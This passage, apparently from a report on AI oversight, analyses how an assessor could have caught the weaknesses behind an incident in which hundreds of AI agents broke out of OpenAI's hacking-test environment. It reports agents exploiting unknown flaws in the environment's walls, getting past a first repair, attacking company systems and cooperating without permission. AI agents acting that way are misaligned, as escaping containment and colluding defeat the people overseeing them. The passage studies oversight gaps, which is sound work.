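| Monitoring that concentrated on models used for internal coding | Compare the list of monitored work with the list of all work involving capable models |
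| Tasks that may have been impossible | Ask who checks that a test can be passed, then have specialists try the unsolved tasks |
| Unknown flaws in the shared service | Have security experts and AI models try to break it |
| Agents that learned to cooperate without permission | Run controlled experiments and search training records |

The first three weaknesses are organisational, and an assessor could have found them without foreseeing an attack by hundreds of agents. The third was especially important because OpenAI had deliberately removed other safeguards for the hacking test. OpenAI later found in experiments that a model's tendency to attack the company's systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. Without those, the company depended heavily on the test environment to contain the model.

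Interviews with managers could not have revealed the flaws that the agents used in the test environment's walls, because even the software's maker did not know about them. The first repair did not stop the agents. An organisational assessor could only have asked whether OpenAI regularly attacked its own test environment and what would happen if the walls failed. OpenAI's account suggests that its answer to the second question would have been unsatisfactory.

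Timing would also have mattered. A two-week visit at a random time of year has only about a 15 per cent chance of overlapping with the six weeks between 26 May and 7 July, after staff had signs of trouble and before the break-in. An assessor could have discovered at other times too that there was no rule for stopping a test. But an assessor who came in March could not have objected to the restart in July. Only someone who was already inside the company, knew about the June alert and had the authority to keep the test switched off could have done that.
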